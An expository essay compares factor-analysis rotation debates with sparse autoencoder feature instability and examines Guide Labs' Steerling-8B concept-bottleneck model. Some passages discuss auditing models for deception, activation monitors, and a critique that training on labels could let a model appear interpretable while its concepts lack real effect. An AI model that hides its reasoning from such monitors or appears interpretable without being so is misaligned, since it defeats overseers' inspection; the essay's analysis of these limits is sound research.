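The right-hand side gives texts about potatoes a higher food score and subtracts some of the food direction from the potato direction. Both descriptions give the same representation with the same number of active features, so we can't use sparsity to choose between them, and λ plays much the same role as the angle of rotation did for the four tests. The set of texts on which each feature is active does stay fixed, and their theorem for hierarchies guarantees only that these sets can be recovered. An auditor who asks whether a text activates the potato feature therefore gets the same answer under every λ. But the result depends on λ if the auditor reads the food score as a measure of how much the text is about food, or removes the potato direction from the model to see what changes.

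These tests also cover a narrow range of models, since both of Peng and colleagues' models produce one vector for a whole text. The researchers suggest testing the theory next on the activations inside language models, which most audits examine.

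## The view that only the subspace is real and the axes are conventions

Sparsity can fail to determine the axes even when its assumptions hold, as with the food and potato directions. Some psychologists and interpretability researchers think this is normal. They hold that the data determine a subspace, and that the axes inside it are a convention, like measuring longitude from Greenwich. On this view, the plane containing the tests in the four-test example is real, but "general ability" and "verbal ability" name lines that somebody chose to draw across it.

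### How many small causes imitate a large one

A single factor makes each correlation a product of two loadings, so any four tests should satisfy

*r*₁₃ *r*₂₄ = *r*₁₄ *r*₂₃

Spearman found that real tests came close to this pattern, and he took it as a sign of a general ability. Godfrey Thomson, an educational psychologist, showed in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916) that the pattern can appear without a general ability. He made up test scores by throwing dice. Each test score was the sum of several dice, and some dice counted towards more than one test, but no die counted towards all of them. The correlations between the tests still followed Spearman's pattern closely.

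Thomson later developed this into a sampling theory of ability. Suppose a mind contains *N* small independent causes, which he called bonds, each with variance one. Test *i* draws a random share *p*ᵢ of them and adds them up, so its variance is *p*ᵢ*N*. Two tests have on average *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*N* bonds in common, and this number is their covariance. The expected correlation is therefore about

*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*N* / √(*p*ᵢ*N* · *p*ⱼ*N*) = √*p*ᵢ · √*p*ⱼ

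This correlation is a product of two numbers, one for each test, as in Spearman's model. A factor analyst would report one general factor on which test *i* loads √*p*ᵢ. A test that draws on half the bonds would load 0.71, and one that draws on a tenth would load 0.32. The total of all *N* bonds has exactly these correlations with the tests, so the factor corresponds to that total. But the total has no effect beyond those of the individual bonds.

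The correlations among the four tests can arise in this way too. Suppose each test adds up 100 bonds. Every group of three tests shares 16 bonds that the fourth test doesn't use, the two verbal tests share a further 32, the two number tests share another 32, and each test has 20 to itself. Two tests from the same pair then share 64 bonds and tests from different pairs share 32, which gives the correlations of 0.64 and 0.32. No bond affects all four tests, yet the description with a general factor fits perfectly, with a loading of 0.693 on every test. The factor model also gives each test a unique variance of 0.36, although only 20 of its 100 bonds are unique to it.

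We therefore can't tell from correlations alone whether a general factor is one cause or a summary of many. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) reached this conclusion in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. Thomson's theory is weak because nobody has identified the bonds independently of the tests, and with no limit on the number of bonds, it can fit almost any table of positive correlations. It also only partly supports the view that axes are conventions, because Thomson thought the bonds were real, and each bond is a kind of axis. He denied only that each of a few factors could correspond to a single bond.

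### Gould's argument from rotation

Stephen Jay Gould made the more radical argument in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), a history of attempts to rank people by intelligence. Spearman and his successor Cyril Burt had placed the first axis through the middle of the tests, which produced a general factor. Thurstone rotated the axes towards clusters of tests, and the general factor disappeared, with its variance spread over several separate abilities. Since both solutions fit equally well, Gould concluded that the mathematics alone can't justify treating a factor as a thing in the head when its existence depends on the analyst's choice of axes. He called this mistake reification and said Thurstone also made it by believing that his rotated factors were real mental abilities.

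Gould also gave an example in which a strong general factor obviously means nothing. He imagined recording, over ten years, his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies. All five rise, so they correlate and the first factor is large, but it doesn't measure a common ability.

The table of three descriptions supports Gould's premise, because the 0.693 loadings appear in only one row. His conclusion is also correct if it means that good fit doesn't establish a general ability, but it doesn't follow that no such ability exists. A real cause could lie along a direction that a particular rotation doesn't pick out, just as a real street can run north-east on a map whose axes run north and east. To find that cause, a researcher would need evidence other than good fit.

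The psychologist John Carroll, who had reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results for *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), disputed the premise in a 1995 retrospective review of Gould's book, arguing that Gould had misunderstood how psychologists use factor analysis. When the axes are oblique, Thurstone's abilities correlate with one another, and a second factor analysis of those correlations brings back a general factor. Thurstone came to accept such second-order factors.

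In the example, the two oblique abilities correlate 0.5. A higher factor that loads 0.71 on both explains this, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Each test then loads 0.8 × 0.71, or 0.57, on the higher factor. The general factor has returned, though it now accounts for 32% of each test's variance, where the first row of the table gave it 48%. (With only two abilities, the equal split is an assumption, because the data fix just the product of the two loadings. Three or more correlated abilities, which large sets of tests usually have, remove this freedom.)

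Carroll's reply answers the claim that rotation abolishes the general factor. Rotation doesn't remove the positive correlations between the tests, and an oblique rotation moves them into the correlation between the abilities. But his reply doesn't answer Thomson's argument. The bonds in the example produce the same correlations, so the second analysis returns the same higher factor even though no single cause underlies all four tests.

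### What realism about a factor requires

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that the way psychologists use models with unobserved variables fits a realist reading, and not the view that a variable such as "verbal ability" is just shorthand for a set of test results or a useful construction of the researcher's. On the realist reading, the ability exists independently of the tests, and differences in it cause differences in the results. Psychologists speak of estimating a person's ability and of the error in the estimate, and an estimate can only be wrong if there is something for it to be wrong about. The model also makes the test results depend on the ability.

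They contrast this with socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and occupation. A rise in salary raises a person's status, but nobody thinks status is a hidden cause of the salary. Composite scores like this one are conventional in a harmless way.

Their second restriction is that a factor describes how people differ, because analysts find factors by comparing people. General ability might explain why one person outscores another without corresponding to any process inside either of them. Similarly, a direction in a neural network may separate past-tense sentences from present-tense ones even though the network never uses that direction as a unit when it processes a sentence.

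A causal claim about the axes can't be refuted by Gould's rotations or established by Carroll's 460 datasets. Anyone who calls verbal ability a convention can say that a person's score of 1.41 was miscalculated, but not that the person "really" has more or less verbal ability than a correctly calculated score shows. The features of a sparse autoencoder can be read both as conventions and as causes. The encoder calculates each feature from the representation, as an economist calculates socioeconomic status, while the decoder reconstructs the representation from the features as though they had produced it.

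### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Interpretability researchers, unlike psychologists, can repeat the whole search on exactly the same data from a new starting point. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

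Dictionaries of about 32,000 features trained on one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features across seeds, while dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and this share appeared to be levelling off above zero as more seeds were added.

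Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use this description to tell with 87% accuracy which passages activated it. The feature it was matched with in the other dictionary, at a similarity of 0.10, had a vague description about characters inside longer words. An auditor with the second dictionary would have had no reason to report on the court citations or suspect that a feature was missing.

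Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied the size of the dictionary instead. They asked whether its features form a canonical set, meaning one that is unique and complete and whose features don't break down into others. When they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some of these features added information the smaller dictionaries had missed. They also trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary, and it split many of them up. For example, it broke a feature for Einstein into a combination of directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. They concluded that SAEs don't find canonical units and that researchers might choose a dictionary size to suit the task.

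These results may have a different cause from the four-test example, where rotation leaves the fit *exactly* unchanged. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the training objective, which has many local optima where training can stop. Two of these optima may fit the data unequally well, and a better search might bring every run to the same one. Longer training did increase the overlap between seeds. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced it, and the atomic-feature theory would predict at least the effect of dictionary size. Seed dependence shows that current training doesn't deliver a unique answer, but it is weaker evidence that no unique answer exists.

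Overlap also depends on the type of SAE. Dictionaries trained with the ‖*f*‖₁ penalty overlapped more than the now common TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used this penalty and smaller dictionaries, found that over 90% of features were shared.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Comparing only two dictionaries doesn't show whether a feature found in both usually reappears or did so by chance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the seventh layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on the same billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction whose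 cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is well above the 42% for Pythia, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the test used only decoder directions. The average also obscures a split between features that Gerasimov and colleagues call stable, which reappear in at least 95% of runs, and those they call unstable, which reappear in at most 5%.

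| | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Average share of tokens that activate a feature | 0.18% | 0.44% |
| Descriptions that contain the word "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| Descriptions that contain the word "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| Effective number of dimensions, out of 768 | about 500 | about 620 |

A second count for what appears to be the same setting gives 8.0% and 44.7% for the first row. The remaining 38% of features fall between the two thresholds. Given the overall average, they must reappear in roughly six runs out of ten, so a sizeable part of the dictionary is partly reproducible across runs.

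Unstable features mostly respond to spelling. A language model described one unstable feature as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". A typical stable feature responds to the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5, given only the descriptions, sorted 100 features into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy.

To test how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen features to zero and fed the activations rebuilt from the remaining features back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity. Removing unstable features still worsened the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions only slightly, while removing stable features did much more damage. The axes are therefore most uncertain in the part of the dictionary that contributes least. However,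 these results are averages over ordinary text, and a feature that fires on very few inputs would barely affect them even if it were decisive on those inputs.

The most important result for the subspace view is that unstable directions seldom reappear individually but together occupy much the same region in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues took the leading directions of the subspace spanned by one run's unstable features and found that they captured nearly as much of another run's unstable features as the other run's own leading directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary also worked about equally well on the others.

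Sharing a region is a fairly weak form of agreement here. The unstable features spread over about 500 effective dimensions out of 768, or about 450 counting only those that reappear in at most 1% of runs. Either figure is more than half the layer. Some overlap is also expected because every dictionary has to reconstruct the same activations.

Gerasimov and colleagues then used artificial data to test whether a shared subspace could cause the instability. They generated 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 spread freely and 20 confined to a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight directions. SAEs trained on these data found the 80 free directions almost perfectly in every run, but the directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs recovered the plane but divided it differently each time. Any three directions in a plane have some combination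 that cancels out, which violates the distinctness condition of the atomic-feature theory.

The example also counts against the subspace view. The researchers had used the 20 directions in the plane to generate the data, so the axes existed and the SAEs failed to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of them by selecting data points on which just one unstable feature was active, subtracting the contribution of the stable features, and clustering what was left. The cluster centres lay closer to the true directions. The procedure requires the number of directions as an input, which nobody knows for GPT-2. Still, the result shows that one would see a reproducible subspace with irreproducible axes whether the axes are conventional or merely hard to find.

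They also report that the share of unstable features varies widely. At the same dictionary size, unstable features make up 22% of the dictionary at GPT-2's fourth layer, 3% at its tenth, and between 0.5% and 4% in three layers of Google's Gemma-2 2B. In one Pythia dictionary of 65,536 features, they make up 47%. More training doesn't remove them. In the main setting, their share levels off at about 8% with ten billion tokens. Starting a new dictionary from the features that had reappeared most often across runs made it more stable, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

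### Concepts that fill more than one dimension

For some concepts, searching for a single direction seems misguided. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked at how Llama 3.1 8B represents quantities such as temperature, age, colour and date. They took sentences that differed only in, say, the day of the week and plotted the activations along their main directions of variation. The days formed a ring, in order. Colours lay on a curved surface, with hue running around it. When they moved the model's activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of its answers also changed smoothly, so the model does use this arrangement.

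They call such shapes manifolds, a word they admit is "partly convention" and "partly hope". Take an idealised ring of hues. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are two perpendicular directions in its plane, a hue at angle θ has the representation

*h*(θ) = cos θ · *v*₁ + sin θ · *v*₂

Turning both directions by any angle φ changes the same hue's coordinates to cos(θ − φ) and sin(θ − φ), and every φ describes the ring exactly. Sparsity doesn't single out one angle if hues are spread evenly. An SAE might cover the ring with ten evenly spaced directions and describe each hue by a positive mixture of the nearest two. Turning all ten by the same small angle gives another dictionary with the same accuracy and the same number of active features. Red could be at the centre of a feature in one run and on the border between two features in the next. Days of the week are a little different, because they form seven clusters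 and SAE training would favour putting one direction at each.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE can sometimes capture a manifold with a small, fixed group of features. If the manifold lies in a subspace of *k* dimensions, the dictionary must contain *k* features that span it, and the cosine between any two features must stay below 1/(2*k* − 1). If the reconstruction error is small, an ideal sparse decoder then describes the whole manifold with those *k* features. For a plane, all features must be at least about 71 degrees apart. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a dictionary that has split the ring into seven features, one for each day, because neighbouring features are only about 51 degrees apart. When the theorem does apply, it guarantees that the SAE captures the subspace, but which features span it depends on the dictionary.

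In practice, the SAEs split up the manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the nineteenth layer of Llama and found that each manifold needed many more features than it had dimensions. For calendar years, most dictionaries contained some features for the last digit, which became active once a decade, and others for the decade. No single feature represented the year. Researchers who inspect such features one at a time will be able to name each one, but may never notice that the model has an ordered representation of time.

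Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains seed dependence, since separate runs can divide one manifold in different, equally valid ways. The argument is convincing for colours and temperatures. It fits the GPT-2 results less well, because the features that fail to reappear there are mostly about fragments of spelling, which don't obviously lie on a smooth manifold. Smooth concepts may account for only part of the instability, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that a shared subspace explains every unstable feature.

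If a group of features is the right unit, a researcher has to find the group. The angles between features were a poor guide, and Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a model borrowed from physics. For each pair of features, it estimates how much activity in one raises or lowers the chance of activity in the other, all else being equal. Features from the same manifold tend to fire together or to exclude each other. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. They call the method a workaround, because many features respond to more than one manifold and blur the groups. Even so, the results show that people can attach a name to a whole subspace.

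### Fictions and conventions

The evidence doesn't support the general conclusion that named axes are fictions and that a statement such as "the court-citation feature was active" describes nothing in the model. About half of the GPT-2 features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, which we wouldn't expect if the directions were purely conventional. This stability doesn't prove that the axes are real, since every run used the same data and training objective. Some of it must come from the method, because changing the objective changes how stable the features are. With the ‖*f*‖₁ penalty and a similar number of active features, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% unstable, though the reconstructions were worse.

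The more modest conclusion is that the axes are useful conventions. A convention can support true statements as long as everyone knows which one is in force. A ship's longitude is a fact, even though the number would be different if mapmakers had put the prime meridian in Paris. Other statements don't depend on the convention. Let the columns of *V* be perpendicular unit vectors that span a concept's subspace. The part of a representation *h* inside the subspace is *VV*ᵀ*h*, and since (*VR*)(*VR*)ᵀ = *VV*ᵀ for every rotation *R*, it is the same for all choices of axes. An auditor can therefore say how strongly an input involves colour, or remove colour from the representation, without choosing a direction for red. If the auditor removes only the "red" direction, the result depends on which direction the dictionary labels "red".

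Paulo and Belrose read their own results this way. They describe an SAE's features as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and deny that they are a complete list of what the model uses. They compare feature discovery to dividing a space into categories that can always be divided further. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones, perhaps even to establish that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose point out that this hope seems to presuppose one objective decomposition. If there are many, an auditor can still search a dictionary of features for signs of deception, but finding none may only reflect which dictionary was searched.

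Research groups have also become more pragmatic about what they work on. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could solve directly, with empirical measures of progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations and lists the choice between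 interpretation and truth as an open problem.

These changes don't show that the axes are conventions. One of Lindsey's reasons for them is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less reliable for catching problems. Another is that AI systems have behaved badly in ways that somebody has to investigate. Both reasons would apply equally if every model had one true dictionary. A monitor that watches a model's activations for signs of trouble can use any directions that predict the trouble, as long as its developers retest it whenever the model changes. An investigation depends more on the choice of axes, because Lindsey notes that it often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and two dictionaries that rebuild the same activations equally well could give different accounts of that.

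## The view that human labels can fix the axes

If axes are conventions, people are free to choose them in advance. An analyst who takes this view decides what "verbal ability" or "legal advice" should mean, rather than searching a table of loadings or a representation for natural directions. The analyst then picks tests or labelled texts that express that meaning and fits a model constrained to match the choice. Psychologists have worked like this since the 1960s, and a few AI developers now train language models on the same principle.

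### Rotating towards a target

The mildest version leaves the factor model alone and uses human expectations only to choose the rotation. The analyst writes down a target table *T* of expected loadings and looks for the rotation *R* that minimises

‖Λ*R* − *T*‖²

Psychologists call this target rotation, or Procrustes rotation. The matrix Λᵀ*T* can be written as *UDV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* are rotations and *D* is a diagonal matrix with no negative entries. If the axes stay at right angles, the solution is *R* = *UV*ᵀ, which is unique unless *D* has a zero on its diagonal.

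Take the four tests again, starting from the general factor and the contrast. Suppose the target gives each verbal test a loading of 0.8 on one factor and zero on the other, and each number test the reverse. The formula turns the axes by 45 degrees and returns the two near-separate abilities. A target with a general factor and a contrast would have left the axes where they were. Both solutions fit the correlations perfectly, so the choice between them comes entirely from the target. (Since even a random target has a best rotation, a close match means little without something to compare it with.)

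Tuazon, Abubo and Olea (2025) point out in *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* that the sizes of the expected loadings also matter. Lowering the target for the number tests from 0.8 to 0.4 while keeping the zeros moves the axes in the example by about 5 degrees. Few analysts have firm expectations about how large the loadings should be.

Tuazon and colleagues therefore make a weaker assumption, that questions with similar meanings should have similar loadings. They use a language model to measure how similar each pair of questions is in meaning, then choose the rotation that best reproduces the ordering of pairs from most to least similar. Under the general factor and contrast, all four tests have the same squared loadings, so a verbal test looks as similar to a number test as to the other verbal test. Under the near-separate abilities, the similarity is 1 between tests of the same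 kind and 0.45 between tests of different kinds, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule based on meaning thus favours Thurstone's kind of axes over Spearman's, whatever caused the test results.

### Confirmatory factor analysis

Confirmatory factor analysis turns the analyst's expectations into restrictions on the solution. Karl Jöreskog published a general method for it in 1969. The analyst decides how many factors there are and which tests load on which factors, usually by setting the other loadings to zero. A computer then estimates the remaining loadings, the factor correlations and the unique variances so that the implied correlations between tests are as close as possible to the observed ones.

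With *m* factors of fixed variance, *m*² − *m* well-placed zeros remove the freedom to rotate. In general, data can't contradict these zeros, because some choice of oblique axes will always produce them. Only restrictions beyond that number can turn out to be false. Suppose an analyst assigns each of 12 tests to one of three factors, which sets 24 loadings to zero. Six zeros are enough to fix the axes, and the other 18 are restrictions that a study could refute.

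In the four-test example, if tests 1 and 2 load only on verbal ability and tests 3 and 4 only on numerical ability, the correlation between a verbal test and a numerical test is the product of their loadings and the correlation between the two abilities. The model therefore requires *r*₁₃ *r*₂₄ = *r*₁₄ *r*₂₃, as does Spearman's single-factor model. The example meets this condition because all four correlations are 0.32. The model would fail if tests 1 and 3 had the same strict time limit and this raised their correlation to 0.45.

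Passing this test doesn't confirm the names. Another analyst could specify a general factor with equal loadings on all four tests and an uncorrelated contrast with equal and opposite loadings on the two pairs. That model could also have failed the test, but it fits perfectly too. A confirmatory analysis can rule out descriptions that conflict with the data, but it can't distinguish between descriptions that fit equally well.

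The standard test of fit also assumes normally distributed data, and it often fails to detect a wrong number of factors. When a model fits badly, analysts commonly free whichever loading would improve the fit most and try again, which makes the analysis partly exploratory. The label "verbal" affects the model only through the analyst's choice of tests for that factor, so renaming the factor would not change the fit.

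### Labelled scores and concept bottlenecks

Machine learning researchers can use stronger information than psychologists usually have. Nobody can look up a person's true verbal ability, but people can label a sentence as past tense, which in effect supplies the sentence's score on the concept as well as the concept's name.

A probe uses these labels to choose a direction. If it predicts them by least squares, its direction is

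*w* = *C*⁻¹*c*

where *C* is the covariance table of the representation's entries and *c* lists each entry's covariance with the label. There is only one such direction as long as *C* has an inverse, so the labels leave no freedom to rotate it.

The best direction for reading a concept may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the representation. Suppose a representation is *h* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the scores of two concepts and their directions, *a*₁ and *a*₂, are 60 degrees apart. A probe that reads *z*₁ exactly must not respond to *z*₂, so it has to be at right angles to *a*₂, which is 30 degrees away from *a*₁. An auditor would need the probe's direction to measure the first concept but *a*₁ to remove it.

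A probe also can't show that the model uses the property being probed, since a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores that property. This is the main objection to probes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), are meant to solve this problem. They predict labelled concepts from the input and then make the final prediction from those concepts alone. For example, a bird classifier might predict wing colour and beak shape from a photograph, then use them to predict the species.

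This removes the freedom that Han's rotated network had. Rotating a concept bottleneck would mix wing colour with beak shape, so neither number would match its label. Training therefore penalises the rotation even though the final prediction could stay the same.

### Where Steerling-8B's labels come from

Steerling-8B is the largest attempt so far to build a language model in this way. Guide Labs needed labels for more than a trillion tokens, far more than people could read, so it automated the labelling with a system called Atlas.

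The company cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and a language model tagged each chunk with words or phrases for its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags. Software sorted them into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discarded about 17,000 that a language model had rated as incoherent. The language model named the rest. Several rounds of merging near-duplicates left 33,732 labels. About 33,600 describe subject matter, and the others cover tone, references to demographic groups and, in only eight cases, categories relevant to alignment. A smaller model then learned to assign the labels and applied them to all 11 billion chunks of the pretraining data.

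So these labels are human mainly in that people can understand them. Guide Labs tested this on a small scale. Nine annotators looked at lists of words unusually common in texts with a given label. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent or noisy. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. Atlas evidently names word lists well, but the rating test covered only about 0.1% of the concepts in the vocabulary.

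A language model scored how relevant the smaller model's labels were to new chunks of text. The average was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present". Steerling-8B learns its concepts using these labels as the standard.

Instead of choosing a rotation, the analyst had to choose the number of clusters, the coherence threshold and how similar two labels must be before they merge. Other choices would have produced a different vocabulary and so a different set of axes.

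### How training ties the concepts to the labels

For each token, a small network converts Steerling-8B's representation *h*, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an activation *p*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each known concept *i*. The named part *k* is the sum of the concepts' learned directions *v*ᵢ, each multiplied by its activation *p*ᵢ. The discovered part *u* is built the same way from 101,196 further concepts, three times the number of known ones. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design in which only *k* + *u* reached the step that predicts words. The released model also passes the remainder *r* to that step.

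Training minimises the sum of four losses. One is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong words. Another compares the known concepts with their labels. Because the labels belong to whole chunks, it uses the probability that a concept appears at least once,

*P* = 1 − Πₜ (1 − *p*ₜ)

where *p*ₜ is the concept's activation at token *t*. Activations of 0.5 on one token and 0.2 on another give *P* = 0.6, and they would give the same result if they swapped places. The labels therefore influence whether a passage counts as being about landlords, but not which of its words carry the concept. (Guide Labs later added about 400 million tokens with labels for individual tokens.) This loss also counts an unlabelled concept as absent, although Atlas records only what it found in a chunk and doesn't check what is missing.

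The other two losses separate the discovered concepts from the known ones. The reconstruction loss pushes *u* towards *h* − *k**, where *k** is the named part computed from the correct labels. The independence loss penalises covariance between *k* and *u* to discourage the discovered concepts from repeating what the labels cover, but it detects only linear relationships.

With 33,732 directions in 4,096 dimensions, a huge number of different activations would add up to the same *k*. The label loss favours one set of activations over the others. The discovered concepts have no label loss. To save memory, Guide Labs built the directions for these concepts from a shared set of 256, so all 101,196 of them lie in a subspace of at most 256 dimensions. The independence loss keeps that part of the representation apart from the named part, but it doesn't determine the axes within it. For these concepts,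 Steerling-8B is in much the same position as a sparse autoencoder, and people have to name the directions afterwards.

Guide Labs looked at which words each discovered direction makes more likely, and found concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages, and typing errors. Most discovered concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a measure of coherence computed from the model, while most known concepts scored between 0.35 and 0.45. However, the two groups received similar clarity ratings from a language model.

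A trial with smaller models shows how much the meaning of a direction depends on details of training. During training, Guide Labs often replaces a model's predicted activations with the correct labels before the model predicts the next words, so that the directions form around the labels. The company kept doing this half the time in one model and phased it out in another. A language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the words each direction promotes match the concept's name. The score reached about 3.7 in the first model and stalled near 2.6 in the second. Since the two models predicted text equally well, good predictions alone evidently don't make a labelled direction match its label.

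Guide Labs also argues that a fixed vocabulary solves the problem of dictionaries that change with the random seed. Concept 12348 is "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" in every run, so nobody has to match features between runs by their angles. This is an advantage over sparse autoencoders. However, the argument rests on the design, not on a comparison of separate runs. Two runs could use the same name for a concept but activate it on somewhat different texts.

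### What the reported figures measure

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, reports that over 84% of the contribution to the model's predictions comes from concepts. The later technical report gives 87.6%. If *w* is the output direction for a word, it defines this share as

(|*k·w*| + |*u·w*|) / (|*k·w*| + |*u·w*| + |*r·w*|)

averaged over predictions. Known and discovered concepts both count, so the figure doesn't tell an auditor how much passes through labels that existed before training. The absolute values can also flatter the concepts. Suppose the known concepts add 10 points to a word's score, the discovered ones subtract 8 and the remainder adds 2. The share is 18/20, or 90%, yet the final score is 4 and the remainder supplies half of it.

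The announcement also reports that the model detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, which is the probability that a text with the label gets a higher activation than one without it. That is high, but most of the 33,732 concepts must be rare in any given text. If activations with and without the label followed two normal curves of equal width, a detector this good could catch 89% of true cases while wrongly flagging 11% of the rest. For a concept present in one in a thousand chunks, that means more than a hundred false alarms for every correct detection. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more true cases.

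Guide Labs ran two tests of how much the remainder *r* matters, and they gave different results. Deleting *r* from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. But a smaller model trained without *r* from the start made clearly worse predictions throughout. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning where guessing gives 25%, compared with 36% for a model with the remainder. Guide Labs therefore kept the remainder.

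That decision weakens the bottleneck. Since *k* + *u* + *r* equals *h*, the last step receives the whole original representation, and removing the concept module after training would not change the model's unedited predictions. A strict bottleneck would block any information its concepts can't express, whereas randomly dropping *r* during training only discourages Steerling-8B from using such information.

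*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares Steerling-8B's capability with that of six open models of similar size. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while the others range from 48.2 to 67.3, with a mean of 57.8. The others used 2 to 16 times as much computation and also differ in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts. Guide Labs isolated that effect by training smaller models with and without the concept module, and found a small gap in prediction loss that did not grow with size. The largest of these models used less than 1% of Steerling-8B's computation, so the gap at full size is an extrapolation. The same kind of extrapolation predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72.

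### Whether a label means the same thing inside the model

A model trained to display a concept's label may not use the concept. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Steerling-8B*, raised this objection soon after the release. It called the label loss an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the output of the tool people use to inspect it. According to the post, the model could "appear interpretable without the attributed concepts actually having causal effect". For example, it could learn to activate "legal advice" on the right passages while its handling of legal questions depends on other directions.

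Guide Labs replies that each concept's effect on the output is known exactly. Concept *i* contributes *p*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ·*w*) to the score of a word, and deleting the concept at the last step changes the score by that amount. This establishes a causal effect. But the equality, like the exact three-part sum, would hold for any choice of directions, so it can't show that the effect has anything to do with the concept's name.

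Interventions that change what the model writes are better evidence. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) added 100 concepts, one at a time, to the representations behind 20 neutral prompts. A language model then rated the presence of the concept in the resulting text on a scale from 0 to 2. The average rating was 0.015 without the intervention and 0.783 with it. Directions unrelated to their names would not produce such a rise. The quality of the text fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

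The released model had, however, gone through training phases that rewarded it for responding to added concepts. The technical report gives results from before and after those phases, for 72 concepts and a different prompt:

| | Concept present (0–2) | Text quality (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.033 | 1.108 |
| Concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| Concept added, before those phases | 1.072 | 0.972 |
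| Concept added, after those phases | 1.247 | 1.064 |

Most of the effect appeared before the model had any practice, which supports the company's position. But at that stage about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them, so the labels for those concepts had not given the model a usable representation of them.

When Guide Labs suppressed the concept of academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its direction, words such as "ISBN" became less likely, as intended, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The direction has an opposite end that its name doesn't cover, much like the contrast between verbal and number tests. The company now blocks this side effect by changing only the scores of words that the concept promotes.

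Guide Labs reports that intervening on concepts cut harmful answers from 80% to 29% on a set of dangerous prompts, a larger reduction than it got from retraining a similar model on 10,000 corrective examples. The method combined suppressing selected concepts with copying the entire activation pattern of a refusal. Copying a whole pattern could work even if none of the individual labels were accurate, so the result is stronger evidence that the interventions can control the model's behaviour than that the labels are correct.

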